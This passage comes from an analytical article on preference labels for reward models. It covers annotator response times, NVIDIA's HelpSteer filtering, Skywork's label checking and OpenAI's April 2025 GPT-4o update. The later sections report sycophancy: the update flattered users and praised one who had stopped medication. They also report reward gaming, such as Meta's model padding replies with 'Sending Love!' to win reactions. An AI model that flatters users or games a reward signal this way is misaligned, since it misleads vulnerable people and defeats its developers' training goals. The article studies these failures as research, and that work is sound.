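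Measuring agreement also takes more labels. It let the reward model match the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four labels, so a developer would need about 28,000 labels on 7,000 pairs instead of 10,000 labels on 10,000 pairs. The ranking method does seem to use the agreement scores well. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the same scores to the standard method as target probabilities instead of a ranking, the gain was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant.

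None of these results shows that a chatbot trained with the improved reward model would give better answers. The closest evidence comes from simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot run. In those tasks, using known differences in reward to measure preference strength generally improved behavior, but the experiments were small and the differences in performance were often within the margin of error.

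### Did the extra questions hide the signal?

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time failed because the time recorded in MultiPref covers the annotators' extra ratings and reasons as well as their choices. Someone with a clear preference may even have spent longer explaining it.

The correlations fit this explanation without confirming it. For the typical annotator, the correlation between response time and agreement on the pair was −0.08, which has the expected sign but is very weak. If decision time had a correlation of −0.5 with preference strength, and reading and filling in the form made total time vary six times as much as decision time, the correlation between total time and strength would be about −0.08. But it would also be close to zero if decision time contained almost no information about preference strength.

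Agreement between annotators is also an imperfect measure of how strong a preference is. If people with strong minority views decide quickly, their labels weaken the correlation between speed and agreement, even though their response times correctly reflect the strength of their preferences. A fairer test would compare each annotator's response times with that person's own ratings of whether each preference was clear or slight.

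The extra questions can't be the whole explanation, because response time depended much more on the length of the text (a correlation of 0.47). With a simpler form, annotators would still have two answers to read. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation between response time and agreement to −0.05. Longer texts tended to have slightly less agreement, so part of the already weak link between response time and preference strength was due to length.

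A better experiment would show the two answers, record when the annotator chooses one, and only then display the other questions. It would also record how long the annotator spent on each answer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which used people's gaze to predict their choices, reports that they tend to spend more time on the answer they like. Lingering over one answer may therefore be a sign of preference, while going back and forth between the two may be a sign of doubt, and total response time can't distinguish these cases.

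### Telling a confident label from a careless one

Careless annotators could also have made response times in MultiPref less informative. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that some annotators who were always fast may have given poor labels. Ranking everyone's labels together by speed would treat these as the strongest preferences. Suppose 10% of all labels are careless guesses, all fast and right half the time, and a fifth of the careful labels are also fast. Guesses then make up about 36% of the fast labels. If fast careful labels are right 97% of the time and slow ones 80%, fast labels as a whole are right about 80% of the time, the same as slow ones. Speed would then not predict accuracy across all labels, even though it predicts it well among careful ones.

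The damage from careless annotators depends on how they choose. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless label as a coin toss unrelated to the answers. If a fifth of annotators click at random almost instantly on a pair with a true reward difference of 3, the estimate from choices alone is 1.8. The formula that divides choices by times gives 2.9, because the random clicks cancel out and add almost nothing to the total time. When each pair has only one label, ResponseRank has no such protection. It places a fast random click near the top of the ranking, and half of those clicks favor the worse answer.

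Careless annotators who all use the same shortcut do more harm. Suppose two answers are equally good, but three quarters of annotators instantly choose the one that sounds more confident. The estimated reward difference would be 1.9 using choices alone and 4.8 using choices and response times, because instant choices count as very strong preferences in the formula.

Many projects set a minimum time per task. This screens out people who click before they could have read anything, but not people who wait and then guess. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how well people and language models judge how long events last, crowdworkers had to spend at least five seconds on each task. The researchers then removed the workers with the lowest estimated competence, one at a time, until the others agreed well enough. Removing workers this way can also remove minority views.

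A minimum response time based on reading speed can be too strict. An annotator who rejects an answer after ten seconds because it is in the wrong language has done the job properly. Annotators only need to have seen the part of the answer that justified their choice, and a record of scrolling can help establish whether they did.

An annotator's response times across many pairs are more informative than any single time. Someone who is paying attention should be faster on pairs that other people agree about than on pairs that divide them, while someone who clicks through the task is about equally fast on both. Their fast labels should also differ in how often they match other annotators' labels. If an annotator's 20 fastest labels match the majority 18 times, guessing is a very unlikely explanation, since random guessing would produce at least that many matches only about once in 5,000 attempts.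 Repeating the fastest pairs later with the answers in reverse order would provide a second check that doesn't penalize unusual tastes.

Neither check can detect a shortcut that all annotators share, such as always choosing the more confident answer. Pairs with a known correct answer can reveal it if the worse answer is the more confident one. A pharmacist who recognizes a dangerous dose will choose correctly in three seconds, while an annotator who judges by tone will choose the wrong answer just as quickly.

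## HelpSteer and Skywork: filtering and checking labels before training

Most projects don't record response times or repeat questions, so they can't use those checks on labels they already have. They can still remove pairs that annotators disagree on, or have someone check labels against outside sources, before training a reward model. NVIDIA filtered its HelpSteer labels mainly by agreement. The AI company Skywork had people check a small number of labels carefully, then used the results to guide machine labeling of millions of other pairs.

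### How NVIDIA collected and filtered its labels

The annotators of the original HelpSteer2 dataset scored each answer separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons. Three to five annotators from the data company Scale AI judged each pair. They chose one of six labels, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice in writing. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't rate them as equal, because the researchers wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

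The forced choice captured preferences that the separate scores missed. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. Some of these choices may reflect the guidelines rather than the annotators' tastes, since the guidelines told annotators to pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. They also ranked following instructions above correctness, and correctness above formatting and clarity. Under Coyne's classification, this labeling is mostly extension, because the annotators were applying NVIDIA's standard.

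Wang and colleagues then kept only the three labels closest to one another for each pair. They removed pairs whose three labels were more than two points apart, which were 10% of the total. For the rest, they averaged the three labels, rounded the result to a whole number, and removed another 22% of pairs because the result was 0. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
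|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Three closest labels, at most two points apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that average 0 | 0.878 |

### Why the filtered agreement is so high

Suppose five annotators compare two answers and give the labels −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest labels are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the dataset records the second answer as better. This filtering removes the labels from the two annotators who preferred the first answer. Only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators favored the same answer before filtering. The three remaining annotators all agree afterward, although nobody changed their mind or judged more carefully.

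The average of all five labels is 0.2, which rounds to 0. If the researchers had kept the two dissenting labels, they would have removed this pair for showing no clear preference. Because they dropped those labels, the pair enters the training data as a clear preference.

The two-point limit doesn't catch such cases. With five annotators, at least three always prefer the same answer, and any three labels for the same answer are at most two points apart, so the limit never removes a pair with five labels. It can remove a pair with four labels if the vote is 2–2, or one with three labels if the vote is 2–1. Whether a contested pair is kept therefore depends partly on how many people labeled it.

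If five people picked labels at random, the three closest labels would still have a kappa above 0.8. The filtered figures are therefore very weak evidence of reliability, although Wang and colleagues present the final one as showing good reliability. The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 measures how well the annotators agreed. It is well above MultiPref's 0.268, but the two projects used different scales and MultiPref allowed ties.

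Agreement can also rise because people reconsider. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an earlier project in which researchers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion gives people a chance to notice mistakes, though some of the researchers may have just deferred to a confident colleague.

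### Does filtering improve the reward model?

Wang and colleagues tested their filter by training reward models with and without it. They scored the models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Filtered as described | 93.7 |
| Including pairs whose three closest labels are over two points apart | 92.7 |
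| Including those pairs and using all labels | 92.3 |

Filtering seems to have helped a little. The researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to choose the models and to grade them. They did this for all three datasets, which makes the comparison fairer, but a one-point difference could still be partly luck.

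They didn't report what happens if the pairs averaging 0 are kept. A typical example has the labels −1, −1 and 1, meaning three people saw only a slight difference and disagreed about which response was better. Removing such pairs could make reward models worse, since they also learn from close comparisons.

In the summarization study, researchers drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit data and trained a reward model on each. The model trained on the set with a range of agreement levels, which also led to the best summaries, predicted people's choices best. The model trained on the most contested pairs predicted them worst. The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries identically, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

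| Training pairs | Relevance | Coherence | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Range of agreement levels | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Random sample | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.29 |

Training only on contested pairs is clearly a bad idea. The results also suggest that removing all contested pairs makes a reward model worse at judging relevance and coherence. But the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the set chosen to cover a range of them, and the models trained on these two sets still differed greatly on factual consistency (0.69 and 0.35). With only 2,000 comparisons, which pairs are in a set may matter as much as how much people agreed on them.

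Instead of removing slight preferences, a developer can give them less influence. Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m × log P

Here m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one, and P is the predicted probability of the annotators' choice. A strong preference therefore counts three times as much as a slight one. This weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 when the researchers started from an ordinary language model. They suggest that it also limits the harm from labeling mistakes, because annotators are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the two answers are close in quality.

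The written reasons were less useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write a comparison of two answers before choosing one. These models scored 88.1, while similar models trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The reasons may be more valuable to people reviewing the labels, since they can show that an annotator misread the prompt or missed an error.

### Specialists in HelpSteer3

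Filtering by agreement can't remove a mistake that every annotator of a pair makes. For HelpSteer3, the 2025 successor to HelpSteer2, NVIDIA recruited specialists in code, science and languages.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 63.6 for the one trained on HelpSteer2. This substantial improvement may not come from HelpSteer3's specialist annotators, because the two datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers.

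The pattern of gains gives some reason to doubt that specialist knowledge explains them. Such knowledge should help most on difficult questions with correct answers. HelpSteer3's advantage was only 3.7 points on PPE Correctness and 1.6 on JudgeBench, which both consist of such questions, but it was 9.1 on RewardBench 2, which also covers safety and how precisely answers follow instructions. A direct test would be to have specialists and generalists label the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels.

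### Using reward models to find bad labels

Many older datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't be filtered by annotator disagreement. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited one such dataset, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. For each pair, they counted how many of eight highly ranked reward models preferred the same answer as the annotator.

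| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

In 25.8% of the comparisons, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. Yeh and colleagues conclude that much of the dataset is unreliable, but the models also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues later tested two of the eight, ArmoRM and Eurus, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. ArmoRM agreed with users only 60.6% of the time, and Eurus 59.6%. Some of those votes were probably careless too, but models that disagree with people this often can't establish that a label is wrong.

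Like human annotators, the eight models may share mistakes. If each model independently agreed with 70% of labels, all eight would disagree with the same label in about one in 15,000 pairs. They actually did so in about one in 14. Either those labels were wrong, or the models had learned the same biases from similar training data.

To find out which, Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again, 40 from each row of the table. In one pair whose label all eight models rejected, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original annotator had preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys. Of the pairs whose labels all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, the researchers attributed 64% to plain labeling mistakes.

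A label is therefore worth checking when it contradicts the judgments of all eight models. But even if the new annotators had rejected every such label, these clear mistakes would make up only about 4.6% of the dataset. That is well below 25.8%, though the other groups also contain some mistakes. Many of the remaining disagreements had other causes. In the harmlessness data, for example, the new annotators often thought both answers were bad, in which case a forced choice is neither right nor wrong.

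Yeh and colleagues also developed an automatic cleaning method and trained a language model on the cleaned data. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This is encouraging, but the figure includes ties and again relies on a language model as the judge.

Deleting every label that reward models reject will also delete labels from people who noticed something the models missed. An expert whose label contradicts all eight models may have found an error that the models can't detect, so it is safer to have someone recheck the rejected labels.

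### How Skywork checked its labels

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models, and the original labels varied in quality. Checking them all by hand would have been far too expensive.

People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The paper doesn't give an exact number, but a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. That is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final training set. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the labeling cost at most about $82,000, not counting unpaid work by some of the paper's authors.

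Before annotators saw a pair, a language model described the task, estimated how objective and controversial the choice was, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Annotators could then use search engines and the strongest language models available. They had to search the web to check facts, and they had a language model run any code. They were responsible for the final choice and were not allowed to leave it entirely to a language model.

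Each Skywork label took between ten seconds and five minutes. Five minutes is also the shortest time limit that Google's contracted raters reported, but on many factual questions, a language model had already assessed each answer before Skywork's annotator began.

The next step was to extend the checked labels to similar pairs. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model and tested it on the checked labels to find its weaknesses. If it gave the human choice a probability p, the number of similar unchecked pairs they retrieved was

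k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Each wrong prediction by the reward model therefore added eight similar pairs for labeling. A correct prediction added four pairs if the model's confidence was 60% and one if it was 90%.

A group of language models labeled the new pairs. For each pair, the researchers searched the human-checked set for similar cases and included up to eight of them in the models' instructions. A model comparing two explanations of a tax rule, for example, might see how people had judged other answers about tax. The researchers repeated the whole cycle eight times and produced about a million labeled pairs.

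For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, they relied mostly on two reward models, one trained only on human-checked labels and the other on machine labels. They kept an existing label if the first model agreed with it and either the second model or the language models did too. They set aside about 14 million pairs that failed this test.

### What checking added

The best evidence on the value of checking comes from an experiment that varied the annotators' working conditions. The same people labeled three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time. Liu and colleagues added each set to the same starting data, trained a reward model on the result and averaged its benchmark scores.

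| What annotators could use | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the task description and guideline | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| All of the above, plus search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked the labels, so the gain of 0.4 points from annotators working without help could be due to the choice of pairs. The gain of 3.2 points is much too large for that. A second opinion seems to have added little by itself. Most of the improvement came from giving annotators a clear standard and a way to find information that wasn't in the answers.

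The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from human judgment, because the annotators' tools included language models that could also judge the answers. In a related test, a group of language models labeling without humans raised the score by only 0.1, so the annotators probably did more than copy a model's labels. However, the models in that test may not have had the same search tools.

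Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on all the pairs they had gathered by the end of the eighth round, treating the labels in several ways. This comparison separates the benefit of checking labels from that of having more pairs.

| Treatment of the labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 72.2 |
| Filtered by machines without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
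| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the researchers only filtered the labels, and 8.5 when they also reversed the rejected ones. Reversing labels added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. This makes sense, because reversing a label improves the data only if the original was wrong.

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the researchers' reward model. By contrast, about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. When trained on all 26 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the earlier model.

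More data still helped once the labels were good enough. The largest gains came in the final stage, when the researchers added millions of filtered pairs.

### When machine labels can replace human ones

To see how well different methods reproduced the human-checked labels, Liu and colleagues labeled those pairs again.

| Who supplied the new labels | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
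| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked examples | 93% | 84% |

With guidance and examples, language models matched the checked labels more often than people working without such tools. This is a good reason to use the models to apply a standard that people have already set, but it doesn't show that the models' labels are more accurate than those people's. The original annotators had also used language models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, and the examples came from the same checked set as the test.

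If 90% of the checked labels on objective questions are correct, a method that matches 93% of the labels could be right anywhere from 83% to 97% of the time, depending on whether it disagrees with correct labels or incorrect ones. People who match 81% could be right between 71% and 91% of the time. These ranges overlap, so people could be more accurate than the method despite matching fewer labels, and only independently verified answers could show which is more accurate.

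Benchmark results suggest that machine labels are most useful for questions with checkable answers, and that human help matters more for predicting what people will like. Liu and colleagues compared their best reward model with the combined judgment of the language models that had helped label its training data. The language models did better on two benchmarks with known answers, PPE Correctness (89.6 versus 87.2) and JudgeBench (87.8 versus 83.4). The reward model did better at predicting Chatbot Arena users' votes (79.8 versus 75.7).

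Some doubtful labels also remain in the final dataset. People who reviewed a sample of the labels that the two reward models had kept agreed with 86% of them. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million labels. Many of these will be matters of taste, but the training data doesn't distinguish them from errors.

Skywork's method is also poorly suited to recording disagreement. Annotators worked first on objective pairs with little controversy, followed a guideline written for each pair, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

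## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: users' clicks against expert testers

Skywork's annotators could search the web before choosing an answer, whereas a ChatGPT user can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a second without checking anything. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, trained partly on these clicks. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

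Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with or praises users who need correction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some cases that users reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

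OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. To limit the damage, late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This happened because OpenAI chose to reward the model for earning clicks and later chose to launch it even though some of its expert testers had doubts.

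### Clicks as a reward signal

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

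The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change, including the use of clicks, had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the problem in combination. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the simpler explanation that OpenAI had put too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked. An OpenAI model designer also said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Measuring each cause would take an experiment that removed one change at a time, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe one.

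A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, so the click isn't quite a preference label. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict clicks on single answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta. Meta's researchers labeled each answer 1 if a user had given it a "Love Reaction" and 0 if not, trained a reward model to predict the reaction, and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Love Reactions rose by up to 28%. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the reaction score, the model began ending its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A 0 in such data is also hard to interpret, because the user may have disliked the answer or may never react to anything.

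### How a weight can reverse a choice

OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A points out the flaw and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on clicks. Answer B praises the plan and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks carry a weight w and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are

A = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

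B = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

| Weight on clicks | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | A |
| about 29% | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 | B |

Training towards the higher total therefore teaches the model to point out the flaw at 20% and praise the plan at 40%, although the two answers and their four scores do not change.

A developer can cross this threshold without deliberately demoting the primary signal. If the primary signal keeps a weight of 1 and the developer adds clicks with a weight of 0.4, clicks make up 0.4/1.4 of the total, the same 29%. The threshold also depends on the spread of the scores. It would fall to about 17% if B's lead on clicks were 1.0 instead of 0.5.

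The example also shows how changes that pass their individual tests can cause trouble together. With clicks at 20%, A leads by 0.06. If two other changes each raised B's total by 0.04, either one alone would leave A ahead, but both together would put B ahead by 0.02.

### The decision to launch

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, which staff call a "vibe check". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of the expert testers, however, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called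 that decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The mistake looks more avoidable if staff had already identified sycophancy, because a specific problem would have been much easier to investigate than a vague sense that something was off.

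The evidence in the model's favor was also weaker than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better, so the A/B test was poorly suited to showing that clicks were a bad training target. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, which left the testers as the main source of independent evidence about it.

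These testers were experts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which rules out sycophancy. They weren't clinicians. In Coyne's terms, their judgments were extension. They deserved more weight than users on whether the model met the company's own standard, but they had no special knowledge of what users would enjoy.

Still, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that researchers naturally trust what they can measure. A company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. To know how much weight to give the testers, OpenAI would have needed a record of how often their earlier warnings had proved right. It could also have measured the problem by collecting the conversations that bothered them and comparing the old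 and new models' answers for excessive agreement.

Lambert also asks whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the average result of an A/B test could be favorable and accurate while hiding a serious problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to have much effect on the average.

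### Why more clicks don't remove a shared bias

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it can collect far more clicks than any company could buy careful labels. As with paid annotators, larger numbers average out accidents and unusual tastes but not a shared bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 60% of users prefer the more flattering one. With 100 votes, the developer can estimate that share as somewhere between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 votes, the range narrows to 59–61%, and the developer becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the flattering answer is better. Estimating users' reliability from their agreement with one another won't correct this, because users who share the bias agree and so appear reliable.

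More clicks also don't help if the people who click differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, which 400 like and 600 dislike. If 5% of those who like it press thumbs-up and 1% of those who dislike it press thumbs-down, the answer gets 20 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. Its approval appears to be 77%, although only 40% of the people liked it, and it would still appear to be 77% if a million people had received the answer.

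People favor agreement less strongly than the GPT-4o case might suggest. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reexamined that data along with two other datasets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's on about 92% of test items.

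| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is reasonable, because many users' claims are correct and a good answer should agree with them. Cases where the user makes an invalid claim about morality or a relationship are more revealing. In these cases, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly favored the less agreeable answer, by 2.3 points.

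The bias towards agreement therefore varies, and seems to depend on who is choosing, what they are discussing and what the project asks them to do. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ChatGPT, because its voters are ordinary users. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The pattern is consistent with his suspicion, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

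Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect in training. If people choose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward about 0.36 higher. That is small compared with the lead a correct answer should have over a wrong one. But the small reward may be easier to gain, because a model can make almost any answer more agreeable, while it can make an answer more correct only if it has the information to do so.

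Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Their profiles work differently from ChatGPT's memory, so we can't infer from this figure how much memory contributed in April 2025.

### What lay raters miss in emotional support

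People can also reward agreement without noticing it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half venting and half seeking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers measured nine behaviors in three groups. Soothe covers comforting the user, such as by saying "It makes sense that you'd feel frustrated." Reframe covers offering another way to see the situation. Endorse covers agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who is to blame. For example, "They clearly don't respect you" endorses a guess about someone else's motives.

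Two other language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored nearly 9,000 answers. The table shows how far each role moved the scores from the default, in standard deviations.

| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the model more comforting, but the friend role took the user's side more often and the therapist role less often. To find out who notices the difference, Chi and colleagues recruited two clinically trained annotators from a university counseling program, who scored 60 answers, and 94 American adults without this training. Each lay rater read one post and its three answers in random order, without being told which role produced which answer or that a language model had written them. About three lay raters judged each answer.

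| Who is compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and Qwen | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experts' average and Claude | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pairs of lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The figures are weighted kappas, except those for pairs of lay raters, which are intraclass correlations, a related statistic. Lay raters barely agreed with one another about endorsement. In 30 cases, both experts found a particular kind of endorsement in an answer, and a majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of them (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both experts found no endorsement, the lay raters correctly reported none in 86% of cases.

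They also rated the three kinds of answer almost equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4: 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. A developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to notice that the friend endorsed more.

The equal ratings don't show that people prefer endorsement. If people give the same score with or without it, they neither reward nor discourage it, whereas the GPT-4o explanation requires users to reward it. The equal ratings are also weaker evidence of a blind spot than they seem, because the friend and therapist differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on Endorse. A difference that small might barely change the ratings even of people who saw it clearly. A better test would compare ratings of individual answers that contain a lot of endorsement with ratings of those that contain none.

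The experts' kappa of 0.40 for endorsement is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The language models' higher figures don't show that the models were better judges than the experts, because the models were compared with the average of two people's judgments, and averaging removes some of each person's errors.

If the lay raters agree so little because they make mostly different mistakes, a larger panel would help. Under the usual formula for averaging ratings, an individual reliability of 0.08 gives 0.21 for a panel of three and 0.72 for a panel of 30. But the panel would have to answer a specific question about endorsement, because adding more ratings of helpfulness would only measure helpfulness more precisely.

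Endorsement isn't always a fault. Someone whose partner has treated them badly may need to be told so, and the person who wrote the post knows facts that neither experts nor lay raters can check. The study didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards, and its lay raters judged support meant for a stranger.

### What users know better than experts

Only users reliably know what they wanted and whether they got it. A user who runs code finds out whether it works, while a contracted annotator may only have time to read it. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it can draw attention to failures that nobody thought to test for.

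Clicks also come from the full range of real conversations. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen much less of a year earlier. A test set written by its own staff would probably have the same gap.

Users exposed the problem with the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away, and one got the model to say that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". These complaints were more useful than clicks because they described the problem. They may also have come from people other than those who pressed thumbs-up, or from people who recognized the flattery only after several conversations. Clicks record the first reaction to an answer, before anyone has acted on the advice.

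Users are the authority on what suits them in matters of taste, such as warmth, length and humor. They can't decide through their clicks how ChatGPT should treat everyone else, because the people who click are self-selected and so don't meet Coyne's conditions for the authority to decide that. Users' tastes also aren't evidence on factual questions, such as whether radio signals are coming through a wall.

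A developer could use these strengths without letting popularity outweigh accuracy, for example by using clicks only to choose between answers whose primary scores are close, say within 0.1 of each other. In the earlier illustration, the answer that points out the flaw would then win however much users liked the praise. The developer would still use clicks to choose between two sound answers that differ in tone. This method is only as reliable as the primary signal, because clicks could no longer correct its larger mistakes.

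### What OpenAI changed

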